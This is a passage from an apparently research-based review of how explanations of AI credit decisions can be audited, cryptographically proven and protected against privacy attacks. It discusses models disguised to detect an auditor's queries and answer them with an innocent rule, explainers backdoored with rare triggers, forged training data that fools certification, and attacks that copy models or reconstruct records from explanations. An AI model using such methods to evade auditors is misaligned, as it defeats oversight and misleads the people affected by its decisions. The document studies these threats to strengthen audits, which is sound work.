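Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that SHAP falls outside the definition, because it is unclear what region or simple classifier a list of Shapley values implies. The same is true of an amortised explainer such as FastSHAP that outputs only such a list. SHAP is still no easier to audit, because "Postcode −12" makes no prediction about other applicants. Comparing a pool of letters therefore can't reveal a contradiction unless the bank also discloses its reference data.

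A bank can pass an audit with dishonest explanations. For the earlier applicants whose postcode default rate follows exactly from their income, a formula that leaves out the postcode can match every score. If the bank presented that formula as the explanation for everyone, the local loss would be zero and the region would cover all the data. An audit would then be easy, and the bank would pass even though its letters hid the use of postcodes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call a successful audit necessary but not sufficient for trust.

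The theorems also give a dishonest bank a reason to claim very small regions, which nobody can check. A regulator could require every explanation to state its region and to cover, say, at least 1 per cent of applicants. The bank would then have to make claims that a pool of letters could refute. But an honest bank with a complicated model might fail too, since Theorem 5.1 shows that large regions can force explanations to be inaccurate.

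Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe another approach, by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), which checks whether people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. This doesn't require a region, but it does require explanations that recur. If a bank put each applicant's exact income in the letter, few letters would match.

### Auditors who can choose their questions

The audit needs so many cases because the auditor has to wait for random ones to fall in the region a letter covers. An auditor who can submit made-up applications can put all of them inside that region. If the letter's rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the region, 26 queries drawn from it have a 99 per cent chance of finding an error, however small the region is. To judge the letters in general, the auditor then needs a random sample of letters and a few dozen or a few hundred queries for each.

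Choosing the questions also helps the auditor find features that an explanation hides. Random pairs rarely reveal the effect of postcode, because the bank would approve or refuse most people whatever their postcode. The auditor could instead start with the refused applicant and change only her postcode to an average one. The bank would then approve her, so this single query would show that her postcode mattered, even though her letter gave debt as the only reason.

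These savings depend on two conditions. First, the auditor needs to produce realistic applications within a small region, because the local loss is an average over realistic cases. This is hard when features are closely related. Second, the bank has to answer test queries with the model it uses for customers. If the queries look artificial, the bank can apply an innocent rule to them, as Slack and colleagues' disguised model did with LIME's queries.

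Access to the model's parameters removes some of these problems. The auditor can run f privately, so the bank can't limit the number of queries or answer them by hand. The auditor can also use gradients to search for contradictions, and can compute new explanations with reference data they choose. A detector hidden inside f would still work on the auditor's computer, although the auditor would have more ways to look for it.

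The auditor must also know that the model handed over is the one that refused the applicant. The auditor can run it on past applications and compare the results with the bank's actual decisions. If the two differ in 1 per cent of cases, a random sample of 459 applications has a 99 per cent chance of including a mismatch. But a substitute model that bases the same decisions on different factors would pass this check.

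Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of customers can't guarantee trust in such systems, and that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model. They leave open what access the auditor would need. EU law already provides part of the legal power for such audits. Article 58 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice quotes in its judgment, entitles supervisory authorities to all the information they need for their tasks. An authority could use that power to test the bank's model on the applicant's behalf, but she would have to trust the authority's answer because she still couldn't see the model.

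## Can cryptography prove that an explanation was computed honestly?

Cryptography could let the refused applicant check her explanation without relying on an authority. The bank would keep its model secret and send her the decision, the explanation and a small extra file. Her computer could use the file to confirm that the decision and the explanation came from a model the bank had fixed in advance.

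### Fixing a secret model in advance

The bank starts by publishing a commitment to its model. It takes the five numbers in its formula (58, 0.5, −0.4, 1 and −3), adds a long random number to the list, and runs the list through a public function that outputs a short string. The string reveals nothing about the formula, and the bank can't feasibly find a different formula that produces the same string. Without the random number, a competitor could discover a formula this simple by running likely ones through the function until one matched.

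A zero-knowledge proof then links each decision to the commitment. The applicant sees her form, her score of 40 and the published string. The bank proves that it knows five numbers and a random number that match the string, and that the five numbers give her form a score of 40. An honest bank can always produce a proof that passes, while a dishonest bank has only a negligible chance of doing so. The proof reveals nothing else about the formula. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for an insurer, in which an auditor approves the committed model and customers later check that the insurer still uses it for their claims.

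To make a proof, software rewrites the calculation as equations that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. This is easy for the bank's formula, which needs four multiplications. LIME is harder to rewrite this way because it draws random samples, computes exponentials and searches for the best-fitting surrogate.

### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, adapted LIME so that a model's owner can prove its output. The bank begins by publishing commitments to the model's weights and to a random number, r₁. The model's architecture and LIME's settings are public. Each application then goes through five steps:

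1. The applicant sends her form and a random number of her own, r₂.
2. The bank adds r₁ and r₂ to get a key. A hash function turns the key into a stream of random-looking numbers, which determine the altered copies of her form.
3. The bank runs the model on her form and on each copy (300 in the main tests), fits the surrogate, and reports the five largest coefficients.
4. The bank generates a proof that it did all this correctly with the committed weights and the committed r₁.
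5. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

The bank fixed r₁ before it saw r₂, so it can't control the copies or rerun LIME until the postcode drops out of the explanation. This protection depends on the applicant choosing r₂ herself, and only once. If the bank's own app chose the number, or the bank could report an error and ask for another, it could again pick the explanation it preferred.

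ExpProof avoids proving the hardest steps directly. For exponentials, the proof refers to a table of values worked out in advance. For the surrogate, it checks the answer without repeating the search. Suppose the surrogate has a single weight w, and the bank has to minimise

½(w − 3)² + |w|

The best answer is w = 2, which gives the minimum, 2.5. Optimisation theory supplies a second formula, −½v² − 3v, which never exceeds that minimum for any v between −1 and 1, and equals it at v = −1. The bank therefore proves that its answer is the best by supplying w = 2 and v = −1. If it claimed that w was 0, to make the feature look irrelevant, the first formula would give 4.5, which is at least 2 more than the second formula gives for any permitted v.

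ExpProof accepts a small gap because it works with rounded numbers. The limit applies to the total, not to each weight, so a loose limit would let the bank choose among several nearly optimal surrogates.

### What the proof costs

Yadav and colleagues tried four versions of LIME, with two ways of drawing the copies and with or without the extra weight for nearby ones. They measured fidelity by counting how often the surrogate agreed with the model on 1,000 points near the input. The differences between versions were small compared with the uncertainty, so simplifying LIME seems to have had little effect on fidelity. They recommend bell-curve sampling without the extra weight. Using 5,000 copies instead of 300 improved fidelity in every case, but the proving times they report are for 300.

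High fidelity on this measure doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. This LIME uses the model's decisions, not its scores, and in one version every copy lies within 0.2 standard deviations of the original on each feature. Suppose one standard deviation is 15 for income, 10 for debt, 4 for years in the job and 2 for the postcode default rate. The best copy of the refused applicant's form then scores only 44.3, so the bank refuses every copy. A surrogate with no weight on any feature would match the model's decision on every copy without explaining any of them. The bank could still prove that it had computed this surrogate correctly.

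BorderLIME, a variant that Yadav and colleagues also adapted, deals with this problem. It moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, then explains the model around the nearest point where that happened. Its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, but proving them took about four times as long.

| Model | Explainer | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
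|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

These models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights, and the forests had five or six trees. The data were census and credit records with 14 to 23 features. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. A bank that sent 10,000 letters a day, each with a LIME explanation of such a network's decision, would need about 195 hours of proving time a day, which it could spread over several machines.

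### Which lies the proof rules out

| What the bank might do | Does ExpProof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Decide with one model and explain another | Yes |
| Change LIME's settings from one applicant to the next | Yes |
| Rerun LIME until the postcode disappears | Yes, if the applicant chooses r₂ |
| Invent the coefficients | Yes, apart from the small permitted gap |
| Commit to a different model for each applicant | Only if everyone can see that they have the same commitment |
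| Enter a false default rate for the applicant's postcode | Only if she can check the figure |
| Choose convenient settings before committing | No |
| Choose the most convenient of several equally accurate models before committing | No |
| Train the model so that LIME's explanations look innocent | No |

The first row alone is a real gain over comparing pools of letters, because one applicant can now reject a made-up rule by herself.

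But the proof covers only the computation. It doesn't show that LIME is a faithful method or that the committed model is fair. Fairness needs a separate proof, and *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that proves fairness scores for hidden models.

Such certificates can also mislead. Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the test data in advance can forge its training data so that an honestly trained model passes the test but fails elsewhere. One of their models passed an audit with over 99 per cent accuracy but scored under 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. They judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable. The cryptography worked as designed in every case. They propose requiring the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test data.

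### A committed model can still deceive LIME

Slack and colleagues' disguised model combines its detector and two rules in a single function, so the bank can commit to it. ExpProof would then correctly prove that LIME attributes the committed model's decisions to debt. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop an owner from corrupting the model itself.

ExpProof's sampling might make this attack a little harder, although nobody seems to have tested this. Its copies stay close to the original, so a detector trained on more heavily altered copies would probably miss many of them. But LIME's settings are public, so the bank could train its detector on the kind of copies that ExpProof makes. The random key doesn't prevent this, because the detector only has to recognise what such copies generally look like.

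Small changes can also be easy to spot. ExpProof adds noise to every feature, including those that take only whole values. If a form records sex as 0 or 1, a copy might have 0.07, which no real applicant would have. A decision tree can pick out values between 0 and 1 with just two tests. A 16-unit network has less capacity for a detector and two rules, so a small public architecture gives some protection. Larger models would have plenty of capacity for all three.

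### Images and larger models

Proving an explanation of an image is much slower. In *Cognitive oracles*, Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026) consider a service that awards carbon credits after comparing satellite photographs of planted land. If a landowner disputes the result, a jury can ask for a heatmap made with Score-CAM. Score-CAM turns the network's activation maps into masks, applies each mask to the image and measures how the output changes. It therefore doesn't need gradients, which take a lot of computation to prove.

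Esposito and colleagues proved that heatmaps were computed correctly only for a network with 463 parameters. Computing the heatmap took about 4 seconds of processor time. Proving it took about 8,160 seconds, nearly all spent combining the separate proofs into one, and required a 35 GB key. They calculated that the proof would save effort overall only if at least about 2,250 jurors would otherwise compute the heatmap themselves.

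Their proof also doesn't establish that the committed network produced the activation maps. The provider computes the maps outside the proof and publishes a hash of them, which shows only that they haven't changed since then.

Proving a single prediction from a model with billions of parameters takes hundreds of seconds, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). At 200 seconds each, the 300 queries behind one LIME explanation would take almost 17 hours to prove. The paper proposes checking a sample of the computation instead, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but relies on statistical differences between models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of predictions, and it rates the technique as still needing research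 and development.

### What a learned explainer would change

No one seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof of SHAP's feature scores or of a trained explainer's output. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves Shapley-type scores, but these measure the value of training examples, not the influence of features. The discussion below is therefore inference.

A learned (amortised) explainer g could make proofs faster to produce. With LIME, the proof has to cover 301 runs of the model f, or about 180,000 multiplications for a network with 600 weights. With g, it would cover one run of f and one of g. Esposito and colleagues note that proving time generally grows in line with the number of operations, so a simple g with fewer than about 180,000 weights should be faster to prove than LIME. The time saved could be far greater for a large f, provided that g was not much larger than f.

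However, the applicant would also have to trust how the bank trained g. If the bank had trained g to move the postcode's score to debt, it could commit to that g and every proof would pass.

The bank could be required to prove the training too. Such proofs exist for other kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the fine-tuning of language models. The proofs can be slow. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a system for logistic regression, one of the simplest models, that took 72 seconds for each pass through 262,144 records with 1,024 features. For g, the proof would also have to cover the reference data and the target explanations, or the queries to f that replaced those explanations. Even this might not be enough, because Luck and colleagues trained their misleading models honestly on forged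 data.

Spot checks, like those suggested earlier for purchased target explanations, might be more practical. After the bank had committed to f and g, a regulator could pick 300 applications at random and ask the bank to prove how far g's explanations were from slowly computed ones. For a g trained to imitate LIME, the proofs would take about six hours at ExpProof's speed. For a g trained to imitate SHAP, the bank would first need a version of SHAP whose computation it could prove. Spot checks would still miss a g that gave false explanations only for inputs containing a rare trigger, and an f that made the slow method's explanations misleading too.

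### Splitting the secret between computers

In multi-party computation, several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. For instance, the bank could split its postcode weight of −3 into three shares, 8, −15 and 4, and give one to each computer. The computers can add numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply.

*Privacy-Preserving Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (Veugen, Kamphorst and Marcus, 2022) used this technique to train a small decision tree as a surrogate, which is one kind of learned explainer. *XorSHAP* (Jetchev and Vuille, 2025) computed SHAP values for a model with 60 decision trees and 100 features in 4.5 seconds per prediction. Its implementation assumes that every computer follows the instructions, so it protects secrets but doesn't detect cheating.

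Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built Arc, a system that detects cheating. A customer gets a receipt with each decision and can later use it to request an explanation from KernelSHAP. The model's owner must then supply the same model that made the decision. To check this, Arc treats the model's parameters as the coefficients of a polynomial and compares the polynomial's value at a random point with the value implied by the earlier commitment. Two different polynomials with 3.9 million coefficients, the size of one of the models tested, can agree at no more than 3.9 million points. Arc chooses from about 10⁷⁶ points, so a substitute model has practically no chance of passing.

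Arc handles much larger models than ExpProof. Lycklama and colleagues tested it on models with 3,000 to 85 million parameters, although they left the largest out of their most demanding audit test, which combined protection against cheating with a slow network. The checks on the model and data added between a few seconds and a few minutes to each prediction. However, the applicant has to trust the computers' operators not to collude. In the three-computer scheme they tested, any two operators could pool their shares and recover the model. If the bank controlled two of the computers, it could also falsify the result.

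### Trusting a chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor where code runs without interference from other software on the machine. The chip signs a statement of which code it ran there. Duddu and colleagues use this to produce signed records of a model's training and predictions, and they suggest that such a record could also show that an explanation came from the same run as the prediction. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends this approach to large generative models.

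This approach suits learned explainers because the chip can run ordinary training code without anyone having to turn each step into equations. The bank could train g inside the sealed area and give applicants a signed record of the code and data it used. Applicants would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge the records. Someone would still have to inspect the code and data, because the chip would sign a record of dishonest training too.

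## What do explanations reveal that should stay secret?

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an explanation is correct without revealing the bank's formula, but the explanation itself may reveal the formula and facts about other customers. *SoK*, the 2026 survey of privacy attacks through explanations, reviews 25 studies of how to copy a model, find out whose records were in its training data, or reconstruct private records.

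### Copying the model

The bank's formula has four weights and a constant. How quickly an outsider could copy it depends on what the bank returns for each application.

| What the bank returns | Applications needed | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Score and gradient | 1 | The whole formula |
| Score only | 5 | The whole formula |
| Decision and a counterfactual | 4 | Who gets a loan |
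| Decision only | About 40 | Who gets a loan, approximately |

The gradient gives the outsider the weights, and the refused applicant's score of 40 then shows that the constant is 58. With scores alone, the outsider submits one application and then changes one feature at a time. For a model with 1,000 features, that would take 1,001 queries, compared with one query when the gradient is available.

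Counterfactuals also reveal the model's weights. The refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of 54, a debt of 15 per cent, 15 years in her job or a postcode default rate of 4.67 per cent. These are changes of 20, −25, 10 and −3.33. Dividing her 10-point shortfall by each change gives the weights: 0.5, −0.4, 1 and −3. An outsider who didn't know the shortfall would still get the weights in the right proportions, which is enough to predict every decision. Without counterfactuals, the outsider has to search for each tipping point by repeatedly halving a range, and ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

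Gradients also make neural networks faster to copy. *SoK* reports that Milli and colleagues (2019) copied a classifier of handwritten digits to 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Gradients save queries on harder images too, but the attack still takes so many that most services would notice it. Miura and colleagues (2024) needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an attack without gradients needed 20 million.

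### Why hiding the parameters is not enough

Researchers usually call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can't see the model's parameters. *SoK* argues that this label covers very different situations, from services that return only a decision to ones that return full gradients. The survey therefore records what the attacker knows about the model separately from how the attacker obtains an explanation, and it finds five ways of obtaining one.

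| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example at the bank | Would ending the explanation service stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for it | An applicant requests reasons | Yes |
| Works it out from predictions | An applicant changes one entry at a time and compares the scores | No |
| Obtains someone else's | A thief steals a refusal letter | Only for future letters |
| Has inside access | A contractor measures each record's influence during training | No |
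| Uses a published surrogate | A competitor downloads a list of rules that imitates the model | No |

The second row matters most for a bank that hopes to solve the problem by explaining less. Yan and colleagues (2023) copied image classifiers using explanations they derived themselves, which gave them part of the advantage that official explanations gave. Xuejun Zhao and colleagues (2021) used substitute explanations to improve their reconstruction of images from a model that offered no explanations.

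### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a lender trained a model only on people who had missed payments, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had missed payments.

Membership inference works mainly because models partly memorise their training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick explain in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training points, so people in the data often end up further from the boundary than similar people outside it. Measuring that distance using only the model's decisions can take thousands of queries per person.

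Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, get an estimate from a single explanation. LIME's surrogate is a linear function with coefficients e and constant b. If the model switches class at 0.5, the distance from a person x to the surrogate's boundary is

|e · x + b − 0.5| / ‖e‖

For a counterfactual explanation, the attacker uses the distance between the person's record and the counterfactual. The attacker first needs about 30 records whose membership is known, to set the cut-off and to check whether members lie further from their counterfactuals or nearer to them. Testing each person then takes one query. The table shows how often the attack was right; guessing would be right half the time. Growing Spheres is a program that finds counterfactuals by searching further and further from the original record.

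| Data | Features | With LIME | With Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 600 | 85% | 95% |
| Hospital records | 6,170 | 64% | 82% |
| Location records | 446 | 71% | 80% |
| Census records | 14 | Near chance | 49% |

The census model had memorised very little of its training data, so its explanations could leak very little of it. The bank's formula should be safer still, because five numbers fitted to thousands of applicants can't be tailored to any one of them.

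An average success rate can also mislead. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 names, of which 1,000 were in the training data. An attack that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly flags 950 members and 450 others, so 68 per cent of the people it flags are members. Another attack flags 3 per cent of members and 0.1 per cent of the others, which is 30 members and 9 others, so 77 per cent of the people it flags are members. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) therefore treats confident identification of a few people as a worse violation than unreliable guesses about many. Hamdache and colleagues report only average measures.

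Some people may be more likely than others to be among the few an attack identifies. An earlier survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, also titled *SoK*, notes that outliers and hard-to-classify members of minority groups are at higher risk.

### Reconstructing a record

Explanations can also expose the person they are about. Suppose a broker has worked out the bank's weights and averages from his own applications, and then steals the refused applicant's letter. It gives her SHAP scores as postcode −12, debt −4, income −3 and job −1. Each score is the weight times her difference from the average, so the broker can reverse the calculation:

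postcode default rate = 4 + (−12 / −3) = 8

income = 40 + (−3 / 0.5) = 34

The same step reveals her debt of 40 per cent and her five years in the job. According to the 2026 survey, Toma and Kikuchi (2024) proved that exact Shapley values from a linear model always allow this reconstruction. For more complicated models the reconstruction is approximate, but Luo and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. It works even if the applicant's record was not in the training data, so protecting that data wouldn't help her.

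Some explanations contain training data outright. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, studied plots with one line for each person in the training data, showing how the prediction for that person changes as one feature varies. If the refused applicant were in such data, her line on each of the four plots would include her true score of 40. If 40 were the only score on all four lines, an attacker who could match her lines across the plots could read off her income, debt, job and postcode from the points where the lines reach 40.

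This attack recovered many records from neural networks, few from random forests and none from decision trees, whose predictions were all 0 or 1. It took 29 seconds on average on an ordinary computer, and every record it produced was genuine. Müssener and colleagues also attacked explanations that show the most similar training records. Membership inference on these explanations was always right, because a person in the training data appears as their own nearest neighbour.

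### Why the figures cannot be ranked

*SoK* warns against comparing results across these attacks. A copied model's 93 per cent agreement with the original, a membership attack's score of 0.93 and a reconstructed image's similarity of 0.90 are close in value but measure different harms. The meaning of "one query" also varies, because a single LIME explanation can require hundreds of runs of the model.

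A high figure also doesn't show that the explanation was to blame. The relevant quantity is

success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions alone

with the attacker's method, data and number of queries held fixed. Few studies measure it. Liu and colleagues (2024), for instance, used explanations to choose which parts of an image to alter, and built a strong membership attack. But a version that chose the parts without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so much of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

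### What a learned explainer adds

The parameters of a learned explainer g are fitted to both people's records and the explained model's answers, so g could leak either. Anyone with a g that predicts SHAP scores well enough can add them to the average score of 60 to get f's score: 60 − 12 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 40. If the bank let people download g, it would in effect publish a copy of f, and limits on queries to f would no longer protect it.

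The risk to the records is less clear. An overfitted g would probably be more accurate on the applicants it was trained on than on others. An attacker who could compute slow SHAP values could compare them with g's output and look for people on whom g is unusually accurate. Nobody seems to have published this test, or any other membership or reconstruction attack on FastSHAP or a similar amortised explainer.

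The closest evidence comes from other kinds of trained explainer. Naretto and colleagues (2022) found that a surrogate for a whole model could leak more about which records were in the training data than the model itself, and *SoK* links the leak to how closely the surrogate fitted the model and how much it overfitted. Müssener and colleagues cite a 73 per cent attack success rate against Latent-CF, which generates counterfactuals with a network trained on the training data.

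Hamdache and colleagues tested DiVE, which also uses a trained network to generate counterfactual images. On CIFAR-10 their attack was right 84 per cent of the time with DiVE and 72 per cent with a method that only blurs parts of the image. The difference doesn't show that the trained network leaked anything, because the two methods change images in very different ways.

Recovering the input text can be the whole purpose of an activation verbaliser such as AVPO. A company that shared activations, believing they hid its customers' messages, would run a serious risk of exposing those messages.

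### Adding noise to a fitted explanation

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a computation releases. A randomised explainer g satisfies it if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible explanations E,

Pr[g(X) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[g(X′) is in E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can raise the probability of an explanation from 10 per cent to at most about 11 per cent, ignoring δ. A membership attacker who wrongly flags 1 per cent of outsiders can then correctly flag at most about 1.1 per cent of members. With ε = 10, the limit on the increase is a factor of about 22,000 instead of 1.1, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

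Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, built this into a method like LIME. To explain the decision on z, they fit a linear surrogate with coefficients w to m real records labelled by f, by minimising

L(w) = (1/m) Σ π(x) × (w · (x − z) − f(x))²

where the weight π(x) shrinks with the distance from z. They start from an arbitrary w and repeat the step

w ← w − η × (∇L(w) + noise)

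where η is the step size and the noise is drawn afresh from a bell curve for each feature. After each step, they shorten w if its length exceeds 1. They choose π so that one record can change the gradient by at most 1/m, which determines how much noise is enough to hide it.

The method therefore needs a lot of data. For 300 steps with ε = 0.1 and δ at one in a million, its formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.008 if there are 1.5 million records. With 10,000 records, the standard deviation is about 1.2, which is more than the gradient's maximum length of 1. A small bank would have to take fewer steps and accept a rougher fit.

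Patel and colleagues measured the cost as the increase in L(w) over the best surrogate without noise.

| Data | Increase at ε = 0.1 | Increase at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.00043 | 0.0027 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.0022 | 0.014 |
| Census records | 0.00026 | 0.0057 |

Making ε ten times smaller raised the error about sixfold on the first two datasets and 22-fold on the third. On film reviews at ε = 0.1, an average of 3.9 of the private explanation's top five words were also in LIME's top five. Two explainers that add no noise can also disagree that much, so the loss seems tolerable.

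Privacy losses add up, which is a bigger difficulty. By simple addition, 100 explanations at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10. Tighter accounting gives a smaller total, but it still grows with every explanation. Patel and colleagues reduce the loss by starting each fit from a suitable earlier explanation, and they used most of their privacy budget on the first 100 or so queries. After 4,500 queries they stopped using the private records and fitted new explanations to the ones already released. The new explanations were less accurate but caused no further privacy loss, because processing a differentially private output can't make it less private.

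An amortised explainer could benefit from the same rule. If the bank trained g only on private explanations of made-up applicants, g could produce any number of letters without further privacy loss for the people in the explanation data. No one seems to have tested this.

The guarantee mainly covers the records used to fit the explanations. For the records used to train f, it weakens as m grows, so the bank would have to train f privately as well, which can make f much less accurate. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, a film-review classifier was 83.6 per cent accurate without privacy, 81 per cent at ε = 10, 74 per cent at ε = 2 and 52 per cent at ε = 0.5, which is barely better than guessing. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that privately trained models don't suit the usual explainers, and proposes training normally and adding noise to the finished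 explanation instead.

### Cheaper defences

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) edits finished attributions by capping extreme scores, setting small ones to zero and then adding noise. With a cap of 5 and a minimum of 2, the refused applicant's scores before noise would become postcode −5, debt −4, income −3 and job 0. Across 15 explainers for image classifiers, its defences cut membership leakage by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with a reported average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent.

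That second figure means less than it appears to, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. This tests robustness, not faithfulness. In the example, capping makes the postcode look barely more important than debt, although the postcode mattered three times as much. They also acknowledge that their defences have no formal guarantee.

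Query limits help against attacks that need thousands of queries, but not against someone who can copy a linear model with one gradient or four counterfactuals. An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. Protecting only the predictions is also not enough. Liu and colleagues' attack still scored between 0.87 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, against a defence that disguised the model's confidence but left the explanations unchanged.

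### Explaining without pooling data

Several banks might want to explain a shared model without showing each other their customers' records. For a linear model, SHAP needs only the average of each feature. Suppose one bank has 6,000 customers with an average postcode default rate of 3 per cent, and another has 4,000 with an average of 5.5 per cent. They can combine their totals to get an overall average of 4 per cent, which gives the refused applicant a postcode score of −12, as before. If each bank used only its own customers as reference data, the same applicant would score −15 at the first bank and −7.5 at the second.

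Exchanging totals is safer than exchanging records, and the multi-party computation described earlier can hide even the totals. For complicated models, organisations often use federated learning, in which each one trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model's parameters. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) points out that those updates can also leak information about individual records. It adds that nobody had yet examined leakage through SHAP in federated systems for financial records. Keeping the data apart protects it only while the banks compute the explanation, because the finished letter reveals as much as it would have if they had pooled their data.

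### How sharp is the conflict?

Vaguer reasons protect the bank and its customers, but they are also harder to contest. Suppose the bank rounds every score to the nearest 5, so that the applicant's letter lists postcode −10, debt −5, income −5 and job 0. A thief who knows the weights now learns only that the applicant's income is between 25 and 35. But the applicant can no longer tell whether an average postcode would have got her the loan. The exact postcode score of −12 would have shown her that her total would then have been 52, above the pass mark of 50. From the rounded score, she can work out only that it would have been between 47.5 and 52.5.

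The experiments suggest that the conflict is mildest for training data. A model that generalises well leaks little, as the census results show, and reducing overfitting doesn't make the explanations vaguer. The conflict is not always mild, though. In *Explanations Leak* (2026), Ezzeddine and colleagues raised the accuracy of a membership attack on brain-wave recordings from 58 to 77 per cent by adding counterfactuals. Differential privacy reduced the leak, with some loss of usefulness.

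Extra detail also doesn't always help an attacker. *SoK* notes that smoothed and averaged gradients helped attackers copy some image classifiers but were less effective on CIFAR-10, and concludes that detail is dangerous when it preserves the quantity an attack needs. Ordinary security does much to protect the applicant's own record. The bank can send exact reasons to her alone, encrypt its copies and delete them when it no longer needs them.

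It is harder to keep the model secret while giving useful reasons, because applicants want to know how much each feature counted. A bank that uses a linear formula can't send out exact SHAP scores and still keep its weights secret.
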